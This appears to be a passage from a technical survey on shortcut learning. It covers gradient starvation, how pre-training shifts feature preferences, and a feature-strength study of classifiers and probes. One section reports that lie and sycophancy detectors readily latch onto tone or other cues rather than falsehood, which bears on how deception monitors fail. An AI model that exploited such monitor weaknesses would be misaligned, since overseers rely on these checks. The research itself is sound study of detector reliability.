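By time 100, the model already gives the correct label 99% probability, so the slope is tiny and the hard feature has almost stopped growing. At time 1,000, a model trained on the hard feature alone would classify an example from that feature with 99% confidence. The model trained on both is only 65% confident when the easy feature is missing, and it gives the wrong answer whenever the two features conflict.

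Counterexamples work against this because the model gets them badly wrong. At time 100, the slope is 0.009 for an ordinary example and 0.98 for a counterexample, where the easy feature contributes −4.24. A counterexample therefore influences the next update about a hundred times as much as an ordinary example.

The same model shows why the counterexample rate matters. Call the rate $\lambda$, and ignore the small contribution of the hard feature. The ordinary examples push $u$ up and the counterexamples push it down, and the two forces balance at

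$$u^* = \log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

which is 4.6 for a rate of 1%. At that point, both groups still push the hard feature up, with a combined strength of $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$. This is 0.18 at a rate of 10%, 0.02 at 1% and 0.002 at 0.1%, compared with 0.5 at the start of training. With few counterexamples, the model can still learn the hard feature, but so slowly that training may end first.

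Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, give a formal definition. If $s_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $z_j^*$ is the trained network's response to feature $j$, then feature $i$ starves feature $j$ when

$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0$$

They prove that strengthening one feature weakens the network's final response to the other when the two features have unequal strength and are slightly entangled across the training examples. The theorem covers very wide networks, approximated as linear in their weights, trained on two-label tasks with the logistic loss and a penalty on large weights. Hermann and colleagues point out that "strength" in this theory combines predictivity and availability, so the theory can't show what happens when predictivity and availability conflict.

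Whether starvation occurs can depend on a small change in the data. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two interlocking crescents of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they moved the crescents slightly apart, so that a straight line just fitted between them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Training for longer, changing the optimiser and adding several standard forms of regularisation did not bring back the curved boundary. They note that starvation can also help if the dominant feature still works on the test data, because it keeps a network from learning weak features that would lead to overfitting.

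### A proof for the XOR problem

Most theory of this kind treats the network as approximately linear, so it leaves out how a network builds new features during training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) avoids that simplification. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is $-x_1x_2$, the XOR of the first two numbers. The third number is a spurious feature that equals the label except in a share $\lambda$ of the examples, called the counterexample rate. The remaining numbers are noise. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains both layers, using a fresh batch at each step.

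As $d$ grows, accuracy provably tends to 100% on examples where the spurious feature is right and to 0% on counterexamples. This happens even with about as many training examples as the network would need to learn XOR if the spurious feature were absent.

The proof follows the weights through training. The spurious feature correlates with the label by itself, so it affects the gradient of every hidden unit from the first step. Neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ correlates with the label alone, so a unit can learn XOR only by building on the small sensitivity to their combination that its random initial weights happen to give it. Early on, both features grow exponentially at similar rates, but the spurious one has a large head start, and the network soon depends on it almost completely. The loss on ordinary examples is then small, and the training signal for XOR fades as the spurious feature continues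 to grow. This second stage takes up most of the training and closely resembles gradient starvation.

The theorem assumes that the counterexample rate shrinks towards zero faster than $1/\log d$ as the inputs get longer. It covers a fixed amount of training, so it doesn't rule out the network learning XOR later. For constant rates, LaBonte and Muthukumar ran simulations with inputs of 100 numbers and ten hidden units. When counterexamples were common enough, several units began to learn XOR after about 500 steps, and the network eventually did well on counterexamples too. Some units specialised in XOR, while others continued to respond to the spurious feature, $x_3$.

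They also analyse an idealised single unit, in which the spurious feature settles at the same balance point $\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$ as in the example above. The XOR feature then grows exponentially at a rate of

$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

This is about 0.40 for a counterexample rate of 10%, 0.09 for 1% and 0.014 for 0.1%. If the idealisation is roughly right, a network trained on few counterexamples will spend a long time appearing to have settled on the spurious feature before it changes.

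Batch size may affect which feature a model prefers. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) predicts that gradient descent on the full dataset favours shortcuts, while the noise from small batches favours core features. On images of coloured digits, their networks learned colour before the digit, and smaller batches reduced the bias towards colour. This needn't contradict the XOR proof, which concerns the early advantage of the spurious feature and requires large batches. But Li and colleagues assume that the network already contains separate parts for the two features, which is much of what a theory should explain.

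The tendency to learn simpler features first is known as simplicity bias. Some theory of it exists for transformers, the type of network used in BERT and most later language models. Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization in LLMs*, study a simplified transformer that learns to do linear regression from examples in its input. It learns the directions of variation in the data one at a time, starting with the direction of greatest variance. Their equations imply that a direction with half the variance takes about four times as long to learn. This setting is very different from a language model that could rely on either word overlap or syntax, because the simplified model is nearly linear and its features aren't alternative ways of predicting the same labels.

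### How pre-training changes the preference

All these networks began with random weights. To find out what pre-training adds, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues built the Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS), in the study that supplied the distinction between surface and linguistic features. MSGS pairs each of four linguistic features with each of five surface features, which makes 20 tasks. In one task, every training sentence with label 1 has a main verb ending in "-ing" and contains "the", while every training sentence with label 0 has neither. The training data therefore fit two rules, one based on the main verb and the other on the presence of "the".

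Each test sentence has one property but not the other, and the sentences come from different templates, so a model can't succeed by recognising the sentence pattern. The linguistic bias score is the Matthews correlation between the model's answers and the labels the linguistic rule would give. A score of 1 means the model always follows the linguistic feature, and −1 means it always follows the surface feature. For a model that gives both labels equally often, the score is twice its accuracy minus 1, so −0.8 corresponds to 10% accuracy. Unlike the English test set of Lovering and colleagues, this one includes target-only sentences, so a model that answers 1 only when both features are present would score 0.

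Warstadt and colleagues pre-trained twelve RoBERTa models from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words from Wikipedia and self-published books. They compared these with the public RoBERTa-base, which was pre-trained on about 30 billion words. They fine-tuned each model on every task with counterexample rates of 0%, 0.1%, 0.3% and 1%. They also fine-tuned each model on control tasks with just one feature, to check that it could learn that feature.

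| Words of pre-training | Counterexample rate at which the linguistic rule overtakes the surface rule |
| --- | --- |
| 1 million | Incomplete even at 1% |
| 10 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already under way at 0% |

Without counterexamples, only RoBERTa-base showed a consistent linguistic bias, and even it often followed the surface feature. Yet most models did almost perfectly on most control tasks. The main exceptions were two linguistic features, adjectives and the construction in sentences like "Sue is eager to sleep", which models pre-trained on fewer than 100 million words learned poorly. Warstadt and colleagues left out results for features that a model had failed to learn, so the smaller models' surface bias isn't simply due to being unable to detect the linguistic features. They conclude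 that models learn to represent linguistic features fairly early but need far more text before they prefer them.

The strength of the preference also depended heavily on the surface feature. Most models used the linguistic rule rather than sentence length even without counterexamples. Title case was the hardest surface feature to overcome, and the presence of "the" and the order of "the" and "a" fell in between. When title case competed with irregular past-tense verbs, the models with 100 million and 1 billion words of pre-training needed a counterexample rate of 1% to learn the verb rule reliably. RoBERTa-base needed 0.1%, or 10 examples in 10,000. When the surface feature was the presence of "the", RoBERTa-base usually followed the linguistic feature without any counterexamples.

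Availability might explain some of this. Title case affects nearly every word of a sentence, and Hermann and colleagues count repetition of a cue among the things that increase its availability. To use length, a model has to combine information from the whole sentence. Lovering and colleagues also found that BERT needed many more bits to learn sentence length than to learn whether a particular opening word was present. But MSGS wasn't designed to test this explanation.

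The main conclusion has a similar problem. The control tasks show whether a model can eventually learn a feature, but not how quickly. If one model learns the "-ing" feature from far fewer examples than another, it will probably favour that feature more. We could say that the model has learned that the feature matters, or that the feature is easier for the model to extract. Warstadt and colleagues choose the first description, while the second fits the extractability hypothesis. Codelengths for the 13 models would help decide between them. If the linguistic features' relative extractability kept improving after the control scores had levelled off, we would have less need to assume a separate kind of learning about which features matter.

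The models differed in more than the amount of training text. Warstadt and colleagues used smaller networks for the smaller datasets to prevent overfitting, and RoBERTa-base's training data also included news and web pages. Because RoBERTa-base was the only model trained on more than 1 billion words, its linguistic bias can't be attributed to the quantity of text alone.

### Learning from a few hundred counterexamples

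Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, propose a different account of what pre-training contributes. They argue that it helps models generalise from the rare counterexamples in their fine-tuning data and doesn't let them extrapolate to patterns that are absent from it. They tested this with ordinary datasets instead of artificial ones. In MultiNLI, they found 727 non-entailed pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. (McCoy and colleagues had counted 261, presumably with a stricter way of matching words.)

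In one study, researchers fine-tuned several models on MultiNLI for 20 passes through the data, much longer than usual. They then tested the models on HANS, where always answering "entailment" scores 50%.

| Model | MultiNLI accuracy | HANS accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-base without pre-training | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa-base (same design, ten times as much text) | 87.4% | 74.1% |
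| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% |

To find out where the improvement came from, Tu and colleagues removed non-entailed pairs from the training data, starting with those that had the most word overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell for every model. After they removed 6.4% of the data, most of the pre-trained models did no better than chance, while removing the same number of random examples made no difference. This is good evidence that the models had learned from the non-entailed pairs with high overlap. Since 6.4% of MultiNLI is about 25,000 pairs, far more than the 727 full counterexamples, the removed pairs must have included some with high but incomplete overlap.

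The timing fits gradient starvation. Accuracy on MultiNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, but accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. The loss on the counterexamples, training pairs with high overlap but no entailment, took more than 15 passes to approach zero. The model in the small example above also fits ordinary examples quickly and learns from counterexamples slowly. Developers commonly stop training when the standard test score levels off, but at that point the model is still learning from the counterexamples.

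Pre-training helped much less with paraphrases. Tu and colleagues trained the same models to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. The Quora data contain 247 pairs that use exactly the same words but are not paraphrases. The team then tested the models on PAWS, whose pairs have high word overlap but often different meanings, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and the same question with "smart" and "dumb" swapped. BERT-base scored 36.1% with pre-training and 40.6% without it, and RoBERTa-base, the best of the pre-trained models, reached only 42.6%.

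Tu and colleagues suggest that the PAWS pairs need more counterexamples because they are harder. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 in HANS. When the researchers trained models directly on about 12,000 examples of each kind, all of them quickly reached 100% on HANS but had difficulty reaching 90% on PAWS. So a few hundred counterexamples can be enough for one target feature and far too few for another, as the extractability hypothesis would also predict.

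The MSGS results contradict the strictest reading of this account, that pre-training only helps a model learn from counterexamples. RoBERTa-base often relied on a linguistic feature rather than the word "the" even when its fine-tuning data contained no counterexamples. But the MSGS models with less pre-training behaved much as Tu and colleagues would expect. They relied on the surface feature unless the fine-tuning data included some counterexamples, and models with more pre-training data needed fewer of them.

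The difference probably comes largely from the target feature. Whether the main verb ends in "-ing" is a simple question about form, while deciding whether one sentence follows from another requires syntax, word meaning and knowledge of the world. Warstadt and colleagues expect a preference for such features to need more pre-training. Pre-training could therefore reduce the number of counterexamples a model needs in both cases, but bring it to zero only for the simpler features.

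### Repeating the test on small models

Most later MSGS results come from the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on roughly the amount of language a child hears. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) describes the first round, held in 2023, which drew more than 30 submissions. The two main tracks allowed 10 million and 100 million words of training text, over half of it transcribed or scripted speech. The organisers included tests of inductive bias in the evaluation.

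Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) report in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* that the large majority of submissions favoured surface features on MSGS, including the winner of the 10-million-word track. ELC-BERT, a variant of BERT in which each layer can use the outputs of all earlier layers, won the 100-million-word track. It showed a weak preference for linguistic features, whereas models in the 2020 study trained on the same amount of text, or ten times as much, had clearly favoured surface features.

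One successful model among so many is weak evidence, but it suggests that the threshold Warstadt and colleagues found, somewhere above 1 billion words, is specific to RoBERTa and its training recipe. The source of the text seems to matter less, at least for grammar. Bazin and colleagues found no consistent advantage for transcribed or child-directed speech over Wikipedia on other grammatical tests, and small GPT-2 models barely beat chance on forming questions whether they were trained on 10 million or 50 million words.

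## Competition between features in current language models

The evidence that relative extractability predicts a fine-tuned model's behaviour comes from models released in 2018 and 2019 and trained to choose between labels. Developers now train much larger models, often by reinforcement learning, in which a reward function scores the text a model produces and training makes high-scoring text more likely. People also give models new tasks by putting a few examples in the prompt, which doesn't change the weights. Several experiments since 2023 test whether models still rely on the feature that is easier to extract under these conditions.

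### Repeating the design with reinforcement learning

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, repeated the design of Lovering and colleagues with GPT-2. In their main setup, the model reads the first 16 tokens of a film review and writes the next 48. It should write something favourable if the prompt has the target feature and something unfavourable if it doesn't. A second model, trained to classify sentiment, gives the prompt $x$ and continuation $y$ together a score $M(x+y)$, which is high for favourable text. The reward is

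$$R_{\text{reward}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} M(x+y) & \text{if } t(x) = 1 \\ -M(x+y) & \text{if } t(x) = 0 \end{cases}$$

rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The model never receives a correct label, only a score for what it wrote.

Cruz and colleagues made six tasks by adding marks to the start of the prompts. Codelengths are in bits, and $R$ is again the spurious feature's codelength divided by the target's.

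| Target feature | Spurious feature | Spurious codelength | Target codelength | $R$ | Counterexample rate needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even number of spaces near the start | Opening dash | 171 | 907 | 0.19 | 50% |
| Rating of at least 6 out of 10 | A word after the rating | 117 | 207 | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | Opening "A" | 113 | 174 | 0.65 | 1% |
| Dollar sign, in second place | Hash sign | 169 | 127 | 1.33 | None |
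| Dollar sign, in first place | Hash sign | 169 | 107 | 1.58 | None |
| Opening dash | Even number of spaces near the start | 897 | 159 | 5.64 | None |

The last column shows how often the model earned a high reward on spurious-only prompts. With no counterexamples in training, the average reward on conflict cases rose with $R$, as the extractability hypothesis predicts. This is a cleaner test than the average F-score that Lovering and colleagues used. Cruz and colleagues also computed the target's codelength by separating "both" from "spurious only" prompts, but without counterexamples the model never trains on that distinction, so the method doesn't partly guarantee the correlation.

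The tasks are less varied than they look in the table. Two use the same features with their roles swapped, and another two differ only in the order of the signs. Cruz and colleagues designed the space-counting feature to be practically impossible to extract, so in the first and last rows any learner would follow the dash. The rating and "film" tasks are more informative, and show that $R$ is a rough guide. Their ratios differ by little more than the variation between probe runs, yet one needed five times as many counterexamples as the other.

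The 50% figure for counting spaces probably doesn't mean the model learned to count spaces. Its reward on "both" prompts dropped sharply when counterexamples were common, and Cruz and colleagues suggest it had learned to write unfavourable text whatever the prompt. At a rate of 50%, only a quarter of the training prompts call for favourable text, so that policy is right three-quarters of the time.

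Their rule for discarding runs would not catch this failure. They dropped runs in which the model did badly on "neither" prompts, reasoning that developers wouldn't keep a model that training had failed to improve. But "neither" prompts call for unfavourable text, so a model that always writes unfavourable text passes. They don't report how many runs they dropped.

Unlike the English experiment of Lovering and colleagues, this one tested target-only prompts, with mixed results. In the rating task, adding spurious-only counterexamples also raised the reward on target-only prompts. In most of the other tasks it didn't, so the model had learned that the spurious feature alone was not enough, but not that the target feature alone was enough. A similar problem appeared when Cruz and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch to continue strings of digits with rising or falling sequences.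 With the harder targets, it did worse on target-only strings than the supervised networks of Lovering and colleagues. Repeating the main experiment with a larger GPT-2, and with a reward based on toxicity, gave results similar to the original.

### Agents that learn when to use a tool

GPT-2 is tiny by 2026 standards, and developers now often use reinforcement learning to train agents that call tools such as web search. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained such an agent on 500 factual questions, which usually need a search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually need Python code. They added a meaningless cue to every factual question, such as a label that looked like an entry in a web index. They then added the cue to mathematics problems, where searching does not help.

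On a set of school mathematics problems, the agent searched 40.1% of the time when the label was present and 0.9% of the time when it was absent. An agent trained without the label searched 1.5% of the time when it was present and 0.1% when it was absent. The extra searches hardly affected accuracy (83.0% with the label, 84.4% without), so checking only the final answers would not have revealed them.

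When Yang and colleagues put programming cues on the mathematics problems instead, the cues had no comparable effect. A header from a Python notebook, for example, didn't make the agent run more code on factual questions like those in training. Extractability doesn't easily explain the difference, because both cues are short, fixed strings at the start of the prompt, and each appeared with every example in one half of the training data. During training, the agent's accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. Yang and colleagues infer that the agent comes to associate a cue with a tool only if it is learning to use that tool successfully. However, the experiment had only two tools, so many other differences between searching and coding could be responsible.

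They also swapped the cues, putting the programming ones on the factual questions. The agent learned those questions well, but the cues raised its rate of searching on mathematics by at most 3.5 points. Before this training begins, the agent presumably already associates searching with a label that resembles a web index. So pre-training may affect the competition between features in two ways, by making a cue easy to detect and by giving it a meaning that suggests a particular action. A codelength for the presence of the cue would measure only how easy it is to detect.

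### Preferences among examples in a prompt

In-context learning, or learning from examples in a prompt, doesn't update the model's weights, so gradient starvation during fine-tuning can't explain an in-context preference for one feature over another. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023), Si, Friedman and colleagues prompted two versions of GPT-3 with sixteen labelled examples in which two features predicted the label equally well. In one prompt, the examples with label 1 were favourable film reviews and those with label 0 were unfavourable restaurant reviews. The researchers then tested the model on favourable restaurant reviews, which it would label 1 if it followed sentiment and 0 if it followed topic.

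The original GPT-3 and a version that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions both strongly favoured sentiment over topic, length, punctuation and particular words. They differed on natural language inference. When word overlap and entailment pointed to different answers, the original followed word overlap 69.5% of the time and the further-trained version did so 39.2% of the time; the remaining answers followed entailment. Si and colleagues suggest that the extra training may have included similar tasks.

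Replacing half of the sixteen examples with counterexamples that favoured word overlap raised the instruction-trained model's use of overlap only to 51.9% and hardly changed the original model's. Telling the models to use overlap made both use it slightly less. The instruction-trained model was much easier to steer towards classifying by genre, such as government reports or fiction, and using the genre names as labels raised its use of genre from 28.7% to 95.5%. These models date from 2022 or earlier, and current ones may be easier to steer. Si and colleagues note that the idea of extractability doesn't carry over straightforwardly to in-context learning.

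### A rating for each feature

In 2026, researchers working with an automated research system from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran a much larger set of contests between features. Their study of feature strength covers 37 features of short passages. Some are added by a program, such as text in all capitals or one random string. Others concern style, such as a casual tone, or content, such as whether the passage makes false claims.

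Each contest follows the same steps. Suppose the features are language (Spanish or English) and type of text (code or prose):

1. A language model writes passages for all four combinations, using the same pool of topics for each.
2. A second model checks that every passage has the intended features.
3. The researchers train a classifier to separate Spanish code from English prose. Language and type of text both predict the labels perfectly.
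4. They test it on Spanish prose and English code, where the two features call for different labels.

The classifier relied on language. The researchers built 663 of the 666 possible pairs of features and trained on each in both directions, so Spanish prose and English code were the training data in another contest. This made 1,326 contests, most of which used Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion weights.

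They measured the result in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two labels. The unit is the nat, and a margin of 5 nats means that one label is about 148 times as probable as the other. If $d_{AB}$ is the average margin in favour of feature $A$ over the two test cells, the study finds that

$$d_{AB} \approx S_A - S_B$$

where $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the strengths of the two features. Chess ratings work in the same way, with one number for each player and an expected result that depends on the difference.

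To test this, the researchers fitted the strengths on all pairs but one and predicted the held-out pair. They did this for a fully fine-tuned model and for a linear probe on the frozen model's token vectors, averaged over the passage.

| | Fine-tuned model | Averaged probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Winner predicted correctly | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| Variation in the margins explained | 74% | 85% |
| If A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C | 98.4% | 99.7% |
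| Rank correlation with strengths in four other models | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 0.99 |

The other models were two larger versions of Qwen3, a Llama model and an OLMo model, with up to 32 billion weights. A predictor based on the passages' vocabulary correctly identified the winner about 67% of the time, and one based on length did little better than chance.

This is roughly what the extractability hypothesis leads one to expect. Taking the logarithm of relative extractability gives

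$$\log R = \log L(s) - \log L(t)$$

which is also a difference between one number for each feature. If $R$ alone decided the contests, each feature would have a fixed place in a single ranking. But the study didn't measure codelengths, so it doesn't show that the strengths come from extractability. The two methods also need different data. A codelength comes from studying a feature in isolation, while a strength comes from contests with other features, so a developer would have to run several contests before predicting anything about a new feature.

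The ranking also held under some other kinds of training. On an earlier set of 21 features, the researchers trained reward models, which score text according to human or machine preferences, and trained other models to write differently depending on the input. When one feature in a pair was clearly stronger, the feature that had won as a label also won here. But with six correlated features instead of two, the results for probes and fine-tuned models agreed less well.

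Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found comparably regular preferences between features outside language. They trained agents to reach an object of a certain shape and colour in a maze, then offered them pairs of other objects. In 89.73% of the pairs left out of the fitting, ratings fitted to each agent's choices correctly predicted which object it would reach more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Agents later trained on a second object still tended to pursue features of the first, and reversing the order of training could change their final preferences. Language models also go through several stages of training, so a ranking of features measured after one stage may not hold after the next.

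### Weak features include lying and sycophancy

The strongest features included the language of the passage and leetspeak, spelling that replaces letters with digits. Both affect nearly every word. The weakest included lying, harmful advice, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and the writer's references to being an AI.

One experiment tested lying and emotional tone as competing features. The researchers fine-tuned a model to separate emotional, false passages from flat, truthful ones, and made the lies as blatant as they could. They then tested the model on the other two combinations, and its labels followed tone in both. It favoured the label "emotional" by 10.4 nats for an emotional but accurate passage about the human skeleton. It favoured "not emotional" by 5.6 nats, or odds of about 270 to 1, for a flat passage that begins "Ocean tides originate from underground clockwork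 engines" and is false in every sentence.

The model may still be able to detect lies, but it tends to use another feature instead when that feature predicts the same labels. Anyone who trains a lie detector therefore has to consider what else distinguishes the lies in the training data. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) starts from the same problem with deception probes.

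### Why a linear probe follows the larger difference

For probes, a short derivation explains most of the ranking. Let $\Delta_A$ be the difference between the average vector of passages with feature $A$ and that of passages without it, with feature $B$ balanced across both groups. Define $\Delta_B$ in the same way. Suppose that the features simply add up, so that a passage has the vector

$$h = \mu + \tfrac{1}{2}(a\,\Delta_A + b\,\Delta_B) + \text{noise}$$

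where $\mu$ is a baseline, $a$ is +1 if the passage has feature $A$ and −1 if it doesn't, and $b$ does the same for $B$.

In the training data the features always agree, so the averages of the two classes are $\mu + \tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta_A + \Delta_B)$ and $\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta_A + \Delta_B)$. A linear probe with a strong penalty on large weights points roughly along the difference between these averages, $w = \Delta_A + \Delta_B$. Now take a conflict case with $A$ but not $B$. Leaving out the noise, its score is

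$$w \cdot (h - \mu) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta_A + \Delta_B)\cdot(\Delta_A - \Delta_B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert\Delta_A\rVert^2 - \lVert\Delta_B\rVert^2\right)$$

The terms that involve both features cancel. The score is positive, and the probe follows $A$, whenever $\Delta_A$ is the longer vector. If the lengths are 3 and 2, the score is 2.5. A passage with $B$ but not $A$ scores −2.5, so the probe follows $A$ there too. Each feature's strength is half its squared length, so one number per feature is enough.

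Training on the opposite combinations changes $w$ to $\Delta_A - \Delta_B$ but leaves the product the same, so the direction of the correlation shouldn't affect a probe, and in the study it rarely did.

The penalty on large weights matters because it discourages making up for a small feature with a larger weight, as the linear networks of Hermann and colleagues could do. The derivation is only approximate, since features don't add up exactly and averaging over tokens discards token order. Even so, the measured differences predicted the probe strengths well, including those of odd features such as the random string.

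### Where probes and fine-tuned models disagree

The same differences predicted the results of fine-tuning much less accurately. Across the 37 features, the rank correlation between probe strengths and fine-tuning strengths was 0.63. If both sets of strengths were roughly normally distributed, the two rankings would put about 72% of pairs in the same order. Strengths from other fine-tuning contests predicted the winner 92.4% of the time, so a developer who used the averaged probe instead to save compute would lose much of the predictive power.

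The correlation had been 0.87 on the original 21 features. It fell when the researchers added more planted marks and safety-related features, the kinds of feature on which the methods disagree most. Many planted marks were far stronger in fine-tuning than in the probes. A random string takes up one place in a long passage, so it barely moves the average vector, but a fine-tuned model can learn to attend to that place. The researchers favour this explanation but didn't establish it.

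Measuring the vectors at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to give its answer, helped. Differences between activations at that token had a rank correlation of 0.85 with fine-tuning strength. Frozen vectors can therefore be quite informative about fine-tuning, but the result depends on the token position and the layer. Language was strong in the early and late layers and much weaker in the middle ones.

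There are also theoretical reasons not to expect probing and fine-tuning results to agree perfectly. A probe on frozen vectors can't refine the features from pre-training, while fine-tuning may. Anguita (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, finds that in a very simple kind of network, the relative scale of the initial weights in different layers affects whether fine-tuning can both reuse and refine those features.

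Lovering and colleagues let the whole network change when they measured codelength, so none of this counts directly against their work. But it is a reason not to assume that their prediction will still hold if a probe on frozen vectors replaces their measurement.

### Naming the intended feature

A developer who knows which feature should determine the label can say so in the prompt. The researchers tried this by telling the model, for instance, to classify passages by how many specific figures they contained and ignore everything else. They then fine-tuned it on the same ambiguous data.

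Fine-tuned models relied more on a feature when the instruction named it in the large majority of cases, including most of those in which it had been losing to another feature. Some of the strongest features had less influence when named, perhaps because they had little left to gain. Naming a feature had little effect on how the models represented the passage. The averaged probe's results hardly changed, even when the instruction came before the passage and could have influenced the passage's vectors.

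Making the weaker feature more obvious in the text had a similarly uneven effect, shifting fine-tuned models by 3.7 nats on average and probes by 0.22. This reversed 58% of the close fine-tuning contests but only one of the 663 probe contests.

### The number of counterexamples

The researchers also added counterexamples from both conflict cells, labelled according to the weaker feature. For both probes and fine-tuned models, the number of counterexamples mattered, but their share of the data didn't. Neither Jha and colleagues nor Cruz and colleagues could separate the two, because both groups kept the size of the training set fixed.

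*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) suggests why the number of examples might matter. It treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels, which consists of a rule plus corrections for the examples the rule gets wrong. A harder rule takes more bits to state, so it gives a shorter description only when it saves more bits in corrections than it adds. In the paper's experiments, trained networks switched features at the same dataset sizes as the shortest description did, though more gradually.

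By a rough calculation, the information needed to identify the examples on which an easy rule fails depends more on their number than on their share of the data. Identifying 30 failures among 300 examples takes about 141 bits, and identifying 30 among 3,000 takes 242 bits, so a tenfold change in share makes less than a twofold difference. Identifying 300 failures among 3,000 examples takes 1,407 bits, about ten times as many as for the same share of 300 examples.

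This is consistent with the gradient starvation example, in which the hard feature grew at a speed of about $2\lambda$ per step for a small counterexample rate $\lambda$. A larger dataset means more steps in each pass, so with $N$ examples, growth over one pass is proportional to $\lambda N$, the number of counterexamples.

### Training on a third cell

In another experiment, the researchers trained on three of the four cells and tested on the last. The third training cell was one of the two kinds of conflict case, labelled according to the weaker feature. This setup resembles the training data of Lovering and colleagues, which had "both", "neither" and "spurious only" examples. The held-out cell provides the target-only test that their English experiment lacked.

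Adding the third cell, which contains spurious-only counterexamples, moved the model towards the target feature for nearly every pair, typically by 10 to 20 nats. In 69% of cases the model also got the fourth cell right, where the target appears on its own. The model failed systematically when the original difference in strength was more than about 12.7 nats, and most of these failures involved safety-related behaviours such as lying. The third cell barely helped when the spurious feature was leetspeak or another change to the whole text. Spurious-only counterexamples can therefore teach a model to use the target on its own, but they are least dependable for the features where they are most needed.

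### Larger models

The researchers repeated the contests for the safety-related features with Qwen3.6-27B, which has about sixteen times as many weights. All of these features became stronger in fine-tuning. Harmful advice gained the most, while lying and sycophancy were still weak. At this size, naming the intended feature worked well even for lying. Probes on the larger model improved less.

### Near ties and reversals

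Assigning each feature a single strength works badly when two features are about equally strong. In roughly 40% of such fine-tuning runs, the model gave the same label to almost every input and used neither feature. Training again on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model used.

In some fine-tuning contests, the direction of the correlation between two features also affected which one the model learned. The model learned mood when confident passages were happy and hedged ones sad, but it learned confidence when the moods were swapped. The result of the contest between sycophancy and hedging also reversed with the direction of the correlation. Fixed feature strengths can't produce these reversals. The researchers couldn't find the cause, although reversals were more common when the features were correlated in the model's vectors.

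### How far the researchers trust the study

The researchers think there is about an 80% chance that the overall story is right, but that at least one conclusion is more likely than not to be wrong. People designed the experiments, but AI systems carried out most of the work and sometimes misunderstood their instructions. The researchers checked that the designs and baselines made sense and that the code reproduced the main numbers, but didn't review the code in detail.

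Their biggest worry is the generated text, of which they read only a sample. Proebsting and Poliak's results with SNLI give some support to this worry, since language models left strong artifacts in the datasets they wrote. If the model that wrote the passages had a recognisable way of writing lies, a classifier could have used that style instead of the falsehoods. That would tend to make lying look like a stronger feature than it is, so it wouldn't easily explain why lying ranked near the bottom. Artifacts could still have raised or lowered the ranks of other features, and human-written passages would be a useful check.

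## Reliability when deployed inputs differ from the training data

A classifier that follows tone instead of truth gives the right answer whenever the two agree, so its reliance on tone affects users only on inputs where tone and truth conflict. Its reliability in use depends on how common those inputs are and how badly it does on them.

### From reliance to errors in use

The argument that surface reliance makes deployed systems unreliable has three premises:

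1. The model relies on a spurious feature, so it is much less accurate on conflict cases than on agreeing cases, where both features call for the same label.
2. The test set has the same correlation as the training data, so it contains few conflict cases.
3. Conflict cases are more common among the inputs that the model receives in use.

If all three are true, the model will make more errors in use than its test score suggests. Suppose that it gets 98% of agreeing cases and 10% of conflict cases right. If $q$ is the share of conflict cases, its overall accuracy is

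$$0.98(1-q) + 0.10q = 0.98 - 0.88q$$

The table compares it with a second model that ignores the spurious feature and gets 90% of both kinds right.

| Share of conflict cases | Model that relies on the spurious feature | Model that ignores it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 97.1% | 90% |
| 5% | 93.6% | 90% |
| 30% | 71.6% | 90% |
| 50% | 54.0% | 90% |

If 5% of the test set and 30% of deployed inputs are conflict cases, the first model's error rate in deployment is more than four times its error rate on the test. A developer who chose between the models by test score would also pick the wrong one, because the first model scores higher until conflict cases reach about 9%.

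When a test has few conflict cases, improving on them also barely changes the overall score. If they make up 5% of the test, raising the first model's accuracy on them from 10% to 60% adds 2.5 points. At the rate in MultiNLI's training data, where about one pair in 1,500 contradicts the overlap heuristic, the same improvement would add about 0.03 points.

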